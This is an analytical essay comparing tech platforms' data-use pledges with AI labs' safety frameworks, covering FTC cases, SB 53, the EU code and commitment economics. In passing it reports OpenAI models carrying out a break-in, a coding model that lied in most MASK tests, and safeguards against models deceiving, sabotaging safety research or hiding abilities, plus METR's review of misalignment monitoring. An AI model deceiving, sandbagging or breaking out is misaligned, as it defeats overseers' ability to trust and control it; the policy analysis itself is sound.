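When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It did not do so, and it handled its first Critical model under rules it had expected to replace. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only stated an expectation, but the missing update is one reason the standard for Astra was so unclear.

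On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios described this as a rewrite. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the old tracked categories and the old High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, explains how the company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them in internal use, and protects against misuse after release. It covers much of what the rewrite was meant to cover, but as an explanation of current practice.

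For now, OpenAI's practice is stricter than its written rules. That is better than the reverse, but OpenAI could drop controls that exist only in practice without withdrawing any promise, just as Reddit could end its free API. For example, OpenAI could cut its monitoring from 20% of inference computing to 5% without changing version 2, provided its leaders still judged the risk low enough.

Who looks after the framework is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

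OpenAI has made more visible progress on bringing in outsiders. In November it began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. By early December the pilot had run for less than three weeks, too short to show whether OpenAI will accept an unwelcome finding.

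### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a different kind of commitment, a restriction on what a customer may do with a model. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic allowed most military uses of Claude but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use.

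Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, and it threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as the Pentagon. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

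The contract was the smaller part of what Anthropic stood to lose. In court filings, it estimated that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because other customers might also leave. That estimate is probably high, since Anthropic was asking a judge for urgent help. Even so, Anthropic risked far more than Zoom or Adobe did when they promised not to train on customers' files.

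Anthropic sued in two courts, and their first rulings differed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the company's constitutional right to free speech. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Anthropic could keep working with other agencies in the meantime but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling finally decided whether the designation was lawful.

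Amodei rejected the Pentagon's terms two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Calling the company generally principled or unprincipled can't explain both decisions.

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, careless rivals would overtake it. That argument applies less well to its military limits. OpenAI promptly replaced it at the Pentagon, but losing the contract did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, so it could refuse to drop the limits and remain at the frontier. The limits were also easy to understand, and anyone could see whether Anthropic had signed a contract without them. Its safety thresholds were harder to check, because even Anthropic could not always tell whether a model had crossed one.

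The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic will keep both limits forever. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because current models are too unreliable for them, and that objection would weaken as models improve. His objection to mass surveillance was based more on civil liberties and should last longer.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

Most safety commitments never lead to a public confrontation. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In 2024, Apple became the 16th company to sign, joining others such as Adobe, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

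In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) broke each commitment into specific actions and scored all 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed they had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for model-weight security, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

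A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights, so the public cannot tell whether the company kept its commitment. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, but they could still say whether they test their defences or limit which employees have access, and most did not. The commitments were also vague enough that a company could do very little and claim to have complied.

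Many of the 16 companies had not published a short account of their security practices, which is a far smaller burden than delaying a model, so the low scores can't be blamed on the difficulty of the commitments either. OpenAI ranked first, but it also reportedly gave its safety team only a fraction of the computing power it had announced, so its ranking doesn't guarantee that it will keep its other promises.

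### What outside review found

Anthropic's promise to let outsiders examine some of its risk reports is easier to check, because the reviewers publish their conclusions. In addition to reviewing the section on automated research, METR published a review in October 2026 of how Anthropic had assessed the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

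METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

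Anthropic therefore kept its promise of outside review to its own disadvantage. It showed METR unflattering material and allowed a critical verdict to appear less than a week before it filed to go public. But the review shows that a kept promise may guarantee little. Anthropic had promised to assess its models' risks and explain its reasoning, and it could do both while its main protection was that the models were still too weak to do great harm.

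## Who can hold a company to its pledge?

In the United States, the main enforcer of data-use pledges is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which wrote to Reddit in 2024 about its licensing deals. It relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that long predates the internet. Until recently, no regulator had comparable power over safety frameworks. California and the European Union now hold large AI developers to their frameworks, though a developer can still rewrite its framework.

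A company acts deceptively if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, so breaking a pledge is usually deceptive. Revising a pledge is harder to challenge, because the new wording may be accurate. The FTC may then have to show that the change is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

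### Changing the rules after the game

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products, promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their consent. According to the FTC, it began renting that information to marketers in April 2003, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children. In June it rewrote the policy to allow the rentals, without telling existing customers, and kept renting out information it had collected under the old promise until 1 July.

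The FTC settled its case against Gateway in 2004, its first over a material change to a privacy policy. It said that the rentals broke Gateway's promise and that applying the new policy to data it had already collected was unfair. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) identifies the injury as unwanted mail and telemarketing calls. Gateway had to get opt-in consent before sharing the old information or applying any later material change to data it already held. It also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

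The settlement bound only Gateway, and no court ruled on the theory. But the FTC used the theory again in 2023 against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company that had widened the list of businesses it could share customers' data with. As WSGR Data Advisor (2023) noted, the agency called that change unfair even though the company had not shared data under the new policy.

An open revision can therefore still be illegal in the United States if a company applies it to old data. A case against Anthropic would be much harder to make than the one against Gateway, because Anthropic gave its users clear notice and did not apply the change to most old chats. The case would be strongest for older messages in chats that users resumed, since it is at least doubtful that clicking "Accept" beside a preset switch gave the "express affirmative" consent that the FTC required of Gateway. Reddit's users and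 Adobe Stock's contributors would have a weaker case, because neither company had made a promise that the new use contradicted.

### Deleting the model

Gateway's $4,608 would not deter anyone, but the FTC used a much harsher remedy against Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. From July 2018 to April 2019, the company told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on. It was already on for most users, and they couldn't turn it off. According to the FTC, Everalbum had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

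A trained model keeps what it learned from data even after the company deletes the original, as with deleted Reddit posts. Making the company delete the model too deals with this problem, but a regulator might be more hesitant to order this for a bigger model. A frontier lab that had mixed some improperly obtained conversations into a training run could have to throw away the whole model, including what it learned from lawful sources.

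### Do the warnings of 2024 still stand?

In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their promises not to train on customers' data, including promises made in terms of service, in advertising or on an online marketplace. A month later, they warned that it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to start using people's data for AI training and disclose this only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

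Both posts appear to have still been on the agency's website in mid-2026. This has some significance because the FTC had removed at least three other AI posts from the same period, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. But these are staff blog posts, not rules, and the agency's priorities have changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders for any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that users could have used to write fake reviews.

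*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the FTC has dropped broad theories about AI tools but still pursues false statements. The January warning, about broken promises, therefore looks safer than the February one, which depends partly on unfairness. In July 2026, the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, warning companies that they can't correct consumers' expectations with a disclosure buried in terms of service. That statement concerns what AI systems produce rather than what companies train them on, but the reasoning about fine print is the same.

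The closest thing to an AI-training case since then concerns OkCupid, a dating site that in 2014 gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai trained facial recognition models on the photos. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out such sharing, and the FTC alleged that OkCupid placed no restrictions on how Clarifai could use the data and later tried to conceal the sharing.

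OkCupid and its affiliate Match settled with the FTC in March 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* notes that the FTC charged only deception, not unfairness. The case was about OkCupid ignoring its policy rather than changing it. No FTC case against a company for quietly rewriting its terms to allow AI training is publicly known.

The settlement was also mild. It bars the companies from misrepresenting their data practices again, but they paid nothing, because the FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. Nor did it order anyone to delete the photos. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai told the agency in April that it had deleted them, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models too. By then it had held the photos for almost 12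 years.

On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency might abandon these measures. If it does, a company that trains a model on data it promised not to use may be able to keep the model.

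### When do new terms bind old users?

Users can also sue, arguing that they never agreed to the new terms. A clause letting the company change its terms doesn't settle this on its own. American judges generally want evidence that the company gave notice a reasonable person would see, and that the user then did something that counts as agreeing.

In 2024 Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site, tried to bring dormant users under new terms. It emailed them asking whether to keep or delete their accounts. Anyone who clicked a link, even to delete an account, was shown terms that allowed Photobucket to extract biometric data from the photos for AI purposes. Photobucket would treat users who did not opt out within 45 days as having consented. The company says it never went ahead with the AI plan, but users sued. It responded that the new terms required arbitration, a private process that replaces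 a lawsuit.

In March 2026, a federal judge in Colorado had to decide which plaintiffs Photobucket's amended terms bound (Goldman, 2026, *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*). One plaintiff, Pierce, had accepted terms in 2008 under which "continued use" meant accepting any changes. He last logged in in 2014, and the judge held that leaving photos on a site for ten years is not using it, so the new terms did not bind him. Cumming was not bound either, for much the same reason. Hughes was bound, although she had not logged in since 2011 at the latest. Her 2006 terms had advised her to check the site periodically for changes, and the judge expected her to keep checking.

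Goldman, a law professor, could find no persuasive difference between Pierce and Hughes, since Pierce's terms had also told him to review them regularly. He seems right, because very few people reread the terms of a website they abandoned 13 years ago. A federal appeals court had also held in 2007 that customers need not keep checking a company's terms for changes, as Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice*.

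Active users are easier to bind to new terms. A week before the Photobucket ruling, an appeals court enforced new terms that Tile, a maker of tracking devices, had announced by email. One plaintiff said she never saw the email, and another's had gone to a spam folder. The email had set a date after which using the app would count as agreement, and both kept using it past that date. The judges said a mass email would not be enough in every case. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, criticised them for never asking what Tile's earlier terms said about amendments. In August 2026, the same court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement that an employer had emailed to a worker. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the employer could prove only that the message had arrived.

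Pop-ups that users must answer before continuing, like Adobe's and Anthropic's, are about the safest way for a company to give notice of new terms. WeTransfer's current clause, which lets a new date at the top of the page serve as notice, would be hard to enforce against someone who has not visited the site since the change.

These rulings were about arbitration, so a judge might be stricter about a clause that gives a company new rights over people's photos. Even plaintiffs who win may get little. The Photobucket plaintiffs can ask the court to stop the company from using their pictures but can't claim damages. The case covers more than 13 billion photos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026), and the judge has paused the whole case until Hughes finishes her arbitration.

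### Europe's pauses

In the European Union, a company can't make a new use of personal data legal just by rewriting its terms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use, and the two realistic options for AI training are consent, which amounts to opt-in, and "legitimate interests", which works more like opt-out. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. People can then object, and the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

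Meta chose legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and planned to start on 26 June 2024. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June. That December, the European Data Protection Board advised that legitimate interests could justify AI training in some cases. Meta started training on 27 May 2025, with clearer notices, a simpler objection form and measures to remove identifying details from the data.

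A German consumer association sought an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before the training began. The judges provisionally found that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and that users' rights did not outweigh it, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. Courts examine the law and evidence only briefly in urgent proceedings like these, so another court could still reach a different conclusion after a full trial.

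LinkedIn did something similar. In September 2024, it emerged that the company had switched on AI training by default for members in many countries, and 404 Media reported that it had done so before updating its terms. LinkedIn had excluded the European Union, and it suspended training on British members' data after the UK's Information Commissioner raised concerns. On 3 November 2025, it extended the training to members in the European Union and several other places, again by default.

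The regulators obtained an 11-month delay from Meta and a better way for users to refuse, but not an opt-in requirement. Europeans ended up with roughly the choice that Anthropic gave Claude's users, though theirs rests on a legal right that Meta can't remove by editing a policy. The GDPR also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Like deleting a Reddit post, objecting after training doesn't undo the training. Both companies had paused voluntarily, so they could also decide when to resume. The Norwegian injunction of 2026 prevents Meta from making that decision about its commercial terms.

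### When a safety framework becomes law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. After Anthropic published the first in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Most duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble the Californian law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

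| Law or code | Must a company follow its own framework? | May it rewrite it? | Notice it owes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, and it must review it yearly | Publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, and it must review it yearly | Publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
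| EU code, published July 2025 | Yes, if it has signed | Yes, within the limits of the code and the AI Act | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws make it an offence for a lab to break a commitment but put few limits on revising one. A lab that finds a commitment too burdensome can drop it without telling the public beforehand, provided it explains why. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment nearly two months after SB 53 took effect and gave notice the same day, sooner than the law requires.

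The European code limits revision more. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is close to the general promise that Anthropic removed from its own policy. Each signatory still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it can't drop the requirement to have them. The possible fines are also much larger. For a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million, whereas a single violation in California could cost it $1 million. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026, but they are for violating the AI Act, so it would have to show more than a departure from the code.

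### Which document counts?

Labs have responded by writing separate documents for the regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, as Williams and Freund mention, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

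This makes sense for a lab that wants to promise more than the law demands without risking a fine each time it falls short. But it could leave the most ambitious promises in the document hardest to enforce. A regulator would first have to establish which document a company had to follow. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban might cover a promise made only in the voluntary policy, but nobody has tested this in court.

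But the legal documents can also cover risks that the voluntary ones leave out. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but a year later its new framework covered harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU code requires signatories to assess. The law has brought part of that subject back into a framework that OpenAI must follow.

### The complaint against OpenAI

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

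OpenAI replied that it had complied. It told Fortune (2026) that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", and that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

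On that point the critics have the better argument, though it does not prove that OpenAI's reading is wrong. The day before the release, anyone who wanted to know what OpenAI had promised had only the ambiguous text. If a company can decide what its own rule means on the day it needs to apply it, the rule does not bind it very tightly. Courts often read an unclear consumer contract against the company that drafted it, but it is unknown whether a California judge would treat a safety framework the same way.

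Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He told Fortune that you must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so The Midas Project can complain but can't sue for them.

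States can also use ordinary consumer law. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. If a court accepts that theory, a state would not need a special AI law to punish a lab for misleading the public about safety.

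### Boards and trustees

A board can stop a company from dropping a pledge before any regulator hears about it, if the directors are willing to act and can keep their seats. That proved hard at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and took him back within five days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. Most of those directors then left the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that the board's safety committee would keep the power to halt a release. That gives the committee outside backing that the 2023 directors lacked.

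Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board. Stockholders elect the other directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they should have less to gain from a rushed release.

Stockholders would therefore lack the votes to replace most of the board, whether they wanted Anthropic to keep a costly safety commitment or drop it. The trustees could replace directors who abandoned a commitment, but would do so only if they disagreed with the decision, and the trust did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. The trust's powers can also be amended, much like a pledge with a change clause.

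Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have promised to get the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level, which would have placed little burden on it. The February policy requires approval by the board and the trust only for certain Risk Reports, though it also provides for a yearly outside check of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

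Employees may be better placed than trustees to notice a breach. Under Anthropic's policy, staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted Risk Reports and can report possible violations anonymously. SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who knows a lab skipped a required test could therefore go to the Attorney General, who can seek a penalty.

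## What do the data pledges predict about safety commitments?

Laws, boards and employees can slow a company down, but most of the companies in this record wrote their own promises and could rewrite them. People who expect labs to abandon their safety commitments often argue from what the platforms did:

1. A company can rewrite its pledge without anyone else's agreement.
2. Keeping the pledge costs the company more as AI becomes more valuable.
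3. The people the pledge protects can do little to prevent or punish a change.
4. So the company will rewrite the pledge sooner or later.

The three premises do not hold for every pledge. Stack Overflow could not revoke the licence on old answers. Zoom can still build products on old meetings without breaking its pledge, so it does not give up much more than before by keeping it. Anthropic's business customers can take thousands of users elsewhere. All three held for people on Claude's consumer plans, and Anthropic did withdraw its promise to them.

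The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated assumption that a company does whatever pays best. And "sooner or later" needs a date, because without one no kept promise could count as evidence against the argument.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call one version of this problem time inconsistency. A plan that was best when someone announced it may no longer be best once other people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to live there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build there anyway, and the government ends up paying for dams.

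Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, is closer to a platform's archive. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, society would gain most by letting everyone use it. A promise not to train on users' files likewise encourages people to upload them, and once they have, the company gains by training, even if nobody there lied when making the promise. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be stupid or evil for this to happen, because the problem comes from their freedom to choose whatever is best at each moment. They recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and suggest that changes to the rules might take effect only after two years.

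Safety commitments fit this theory less neatly because nobody uploads anything in reliance on a promise to pause, though people may have relied on such a promise in other ways. In the forum debate under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of Anthropic's pause commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples. If the critic is right, Anthropic had already received much of the benefit of its promise before withdrawing it. Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because its rivals had not made matching commitments, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that or the benefit already received mattered more.

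Related research examines how someone powerful can make a believable promise. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied English kings, who could borrow money and then not repay it on time. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. A ruler could try to build a reputation for repaying, but North and Weingast found that this seldom lasted, because a king in a war that threatened his survival cared much more about money now than about credit later. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Government borrowing then grew more than tenfold in nine years, because lenders trusted a king who could no longer break those agreements on his own.

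North and Weingast also describe medieval kings who turned on their old lenders when a richer source of money appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Reddit's conduct was much less brutal but followed a similar pattern, as it stopped accommodating app developers when AI companies were ready to pay for its posts. A lab that relied on safety-minded supporters early on may also need them less once large investors arrive.

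Parliament protected lenders partly because it represented people with wealth. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more bodies a veto makes a government more credible only in some cases, depending on the interests involved. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will likewise hold the company to a promise only if the trustees want that promise kept.

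Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it if they had no remedy when it cheated. A company can also stake its reputation on a promise if outsiders can see both the promise and the outcome. Anthropic's two military limits met that condition much better than its capability thresholds do.

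A third way to make a promise believable is to hand over a hostage, something valuable that the person making the promise loses by breaking it. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies this idea to firms that support a deal by making investments they can't reverse. *The Hostage Problem* (Friedman) uses a medieval story to show that hostages can fail. John Marshal gave King Stephen his son William as a hostage to an agreement, then used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to do it, so John broke the agreement without losing his son.

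Zoom's business customers have leverage over the company because they can stop paying, and might well do so. The public holds nothing of an AI lab's that it could keep if the lab broke a safety commitment. A lab could change this by depositing a billion dollars with an outside body and agreeing to forfeit the money if it trained a dangerous model without the promised safeguards. The body would have to be willing to keep the deposit, and the sum would have to be large enough to matter to the lab.

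### What would make a company keep its word?

In a simple model, a company keeps a pledge as long as

> G < p × R + C

G is what the company gains by dropping the pledge. R is what it would lose if customers, courts or regulators responded, and p is the chance that they do. C is what it loses internally, for instance when employees resign or stop trusting management.

Reddit had made no pledge against selling posts, but it faced the same kind of choice about whether to end a custom that users valued. Its first licensing contracts were worth at least $203 million over two to three years, so G was about $203 million, ignoring the cost of serving the contracts. Reddit's 2023 revenue was $804 million, or $2.2 million a day. Losing all revenue during the planned 48-hour blackout would have cost it $4.4 million, about 2% of what the contracts were worth. Even if a response was certain and C was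 zero, the protest would have had to cost Reddit the equivalent of 92 days of revenue to match G.

Advertising has since grown faster than licensing. In the third quarter of 2026, the revenue category that includes licensing brought in $48 million, or about five days of Reddit's revenue. Three months' share of the first contracts was worth eight to twelve days of revenue at the 2023 rate. By this measure, a long user revolt would threaten licensing more now. But Reddit's shares fell 21% in a day when it had no new deals to announce, so shareholders evidently value licensing for more than its current fees.

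No lab has published equivalent figures, so these are invented. Suppose a lab has promised to pause until its safeguards are ready, which would take six months and cost $4 billion in sales. If it breaks the promise, there is a 20% chance of a response that would cost it $5 billion, so p × R is $1 billion. Resignations and lost morale would cost another $1 billion. The lab therefore drops the promise, because it gains $4 billion by doing so and expects to lose only $2 billion.

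If the safeguards needed only six weeks, the pause would cost about $0.9 billion and the lab would keep its promise. A company can therefore honour a short pause and abandon a long one without any change in its values. In the six-month case, a $1 million fine under California's SB 53 wouldn't change the lab's decision, and neither would a European fine of $600 million, even if the lab was certain to pay it.

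The calculation so far leaves out the danger that the promise was about. If the lab is worth $500 billion and an accident with its model could destroy it, then an added risk of 0.4% costs the lab $2 billion, which is just enough to justify pausing. But if a careless rival would probably cause the same accident anyway, so that pausing removes only a quarter of the risk, the risk would have to be 1.6% to justify the pause. No lab can measure such a risk precisely enough to know whether pausing is worthwhile. The lab would also be counting only its own $500 billion, while an accident on that scale would cost everyone else much more.

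An obvious weakness of the model is that C is unknown, so anyone can explain a kept promise afterwards by assuming that C was high. For example, Anthropic risked billions by refusing the Pentagon's demands. It may have refused simply because its leaders thought the demands were wrong, and calling that an internal cost adds nothing to the explanation.

### Five predictions

The model and the platform disputes together suggest five things about safety commitments.

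| Prediction | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|
| Labs revise commitments more often than they breach them | Open revision carries less legal risk, and most of the platforms chose it |
| The costliest clause goes first | Zoom and Adobe kept pledges that cost them little |
| Duties to publish outlast duties to stop | A report costs far less than a delay |
| Promises to strong customers last longest | Developers kept business data out of their new training defaults |
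| A backlash wins new wording more often than restraint | Etsy added a promise but kept its training permission |

Of the nine changes to safety commitments sorted earlier, seven were revisions, which fits the first prediction. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds cases that don't fit it. The article comes from the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, so it gives one side's account. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test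 where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, then said it had carried out additional evaluations.

If both of these were breaches, and the disputed OpenAI release was too, the count becomes seven revisions and five breaches. The prediction still holds, but narrowly. In all three added cases, the company insisted that its existing rules allowed what it had done. Schelling describes how negotiators who want to retreat look for a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". A phrase like "material increase in performance" leaves far more room for reinterpretation than "We do not train on your files". Reinterpreting a rule is also easier than revising it, because the company doesn't have to announce anything. Little in the data-use disputes suggested that AI labs would reinterpret their safety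 commitments this way.

Anthropic weakened inexpensive procedural rules first, such as how often it ran a full round of tests, contrary to the prediction that the costliest clause would go first. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause and its requirement to protect its models from state-level thieves, but kept the safeguards it had already paid for. Two weeks earlier, it had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one of the old thresholds. This suggests that a clause is most at risk when the company is about to bear its cost. The main counterexample is OpenAI's promise to halt a Critical model, which is potentially the most expensive clause in its framework. That promise fell due in August 2026 and was still in the framework in December.

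Anthropic replaced most of its duty to stop with duties to publish, as the third prediction implies. Schelling's account of threats offers a reason the new duties might last. He advises against tying a threat to one critical point, because when it arrives, both sides will look for a way to avoid carrying out the threat. A series of small steps is more believable. A pause at a capability threshold is a single drastic act, at a point nobody can locate exactly, whereas a Risk Report comes out every few months and is a fairly small burden each time.

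But labs also neglect duties to publish. Anthropic also dropped its promise to argue in writing that the risks of a misaligned model were under control. According to Gallagher, xAI finished its safety framework six months after its own deadline. Jennifer Wang and colleagues found that most companies that signed the White House commitments disclosed very little about how they protect their models. The Risk Reports are less than a year old.

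Powerful customers can defend the promises platforms make to them, but they can't be relied on to defend safety commitments. A business customer that insists on a no-training pledge is protecting its own data, whereas safety commitments mostly protect people who aren't party to any contract. A strong customer may even want those commitments removed. The Pentagon, as strong a customer as a lab could have, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all loosened their rules on military use by early 2025.

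The reaction to Anthropic's new policy fits the last prediction. The company changed its wording on pausing twice but did not restore the promise, and it is not clear that critics caused either change. Public anger had little to do with the cases in which labs did hold back. OpenAI paused work on Astra after a break-in by its own models and worrying test results. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November mainly to improve security and alignment.

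Those delays also test two forecasts from earlier in the year. When version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect any frontier lab to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. In April, thezvi promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. OpenAI held up its largest run for at least ten days, and Anthropic put off training for at least six weeks. Both delays were longer than a pure cynic would have predicted, but neither was long enough to prove either forecast wrong.

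### Where the analogy breaks down

Users can see that a platform has changed its terms if it shows them a pop-up, and many can then opt out or leave. A change in a safety framework also gets plenty of attention, but nobody outside the lab can opt out of the risk, and the public can't see most of what the framework governs. These differences make the labs' promises look less secure than the platforms', although users can't inspect a platform's training data either.

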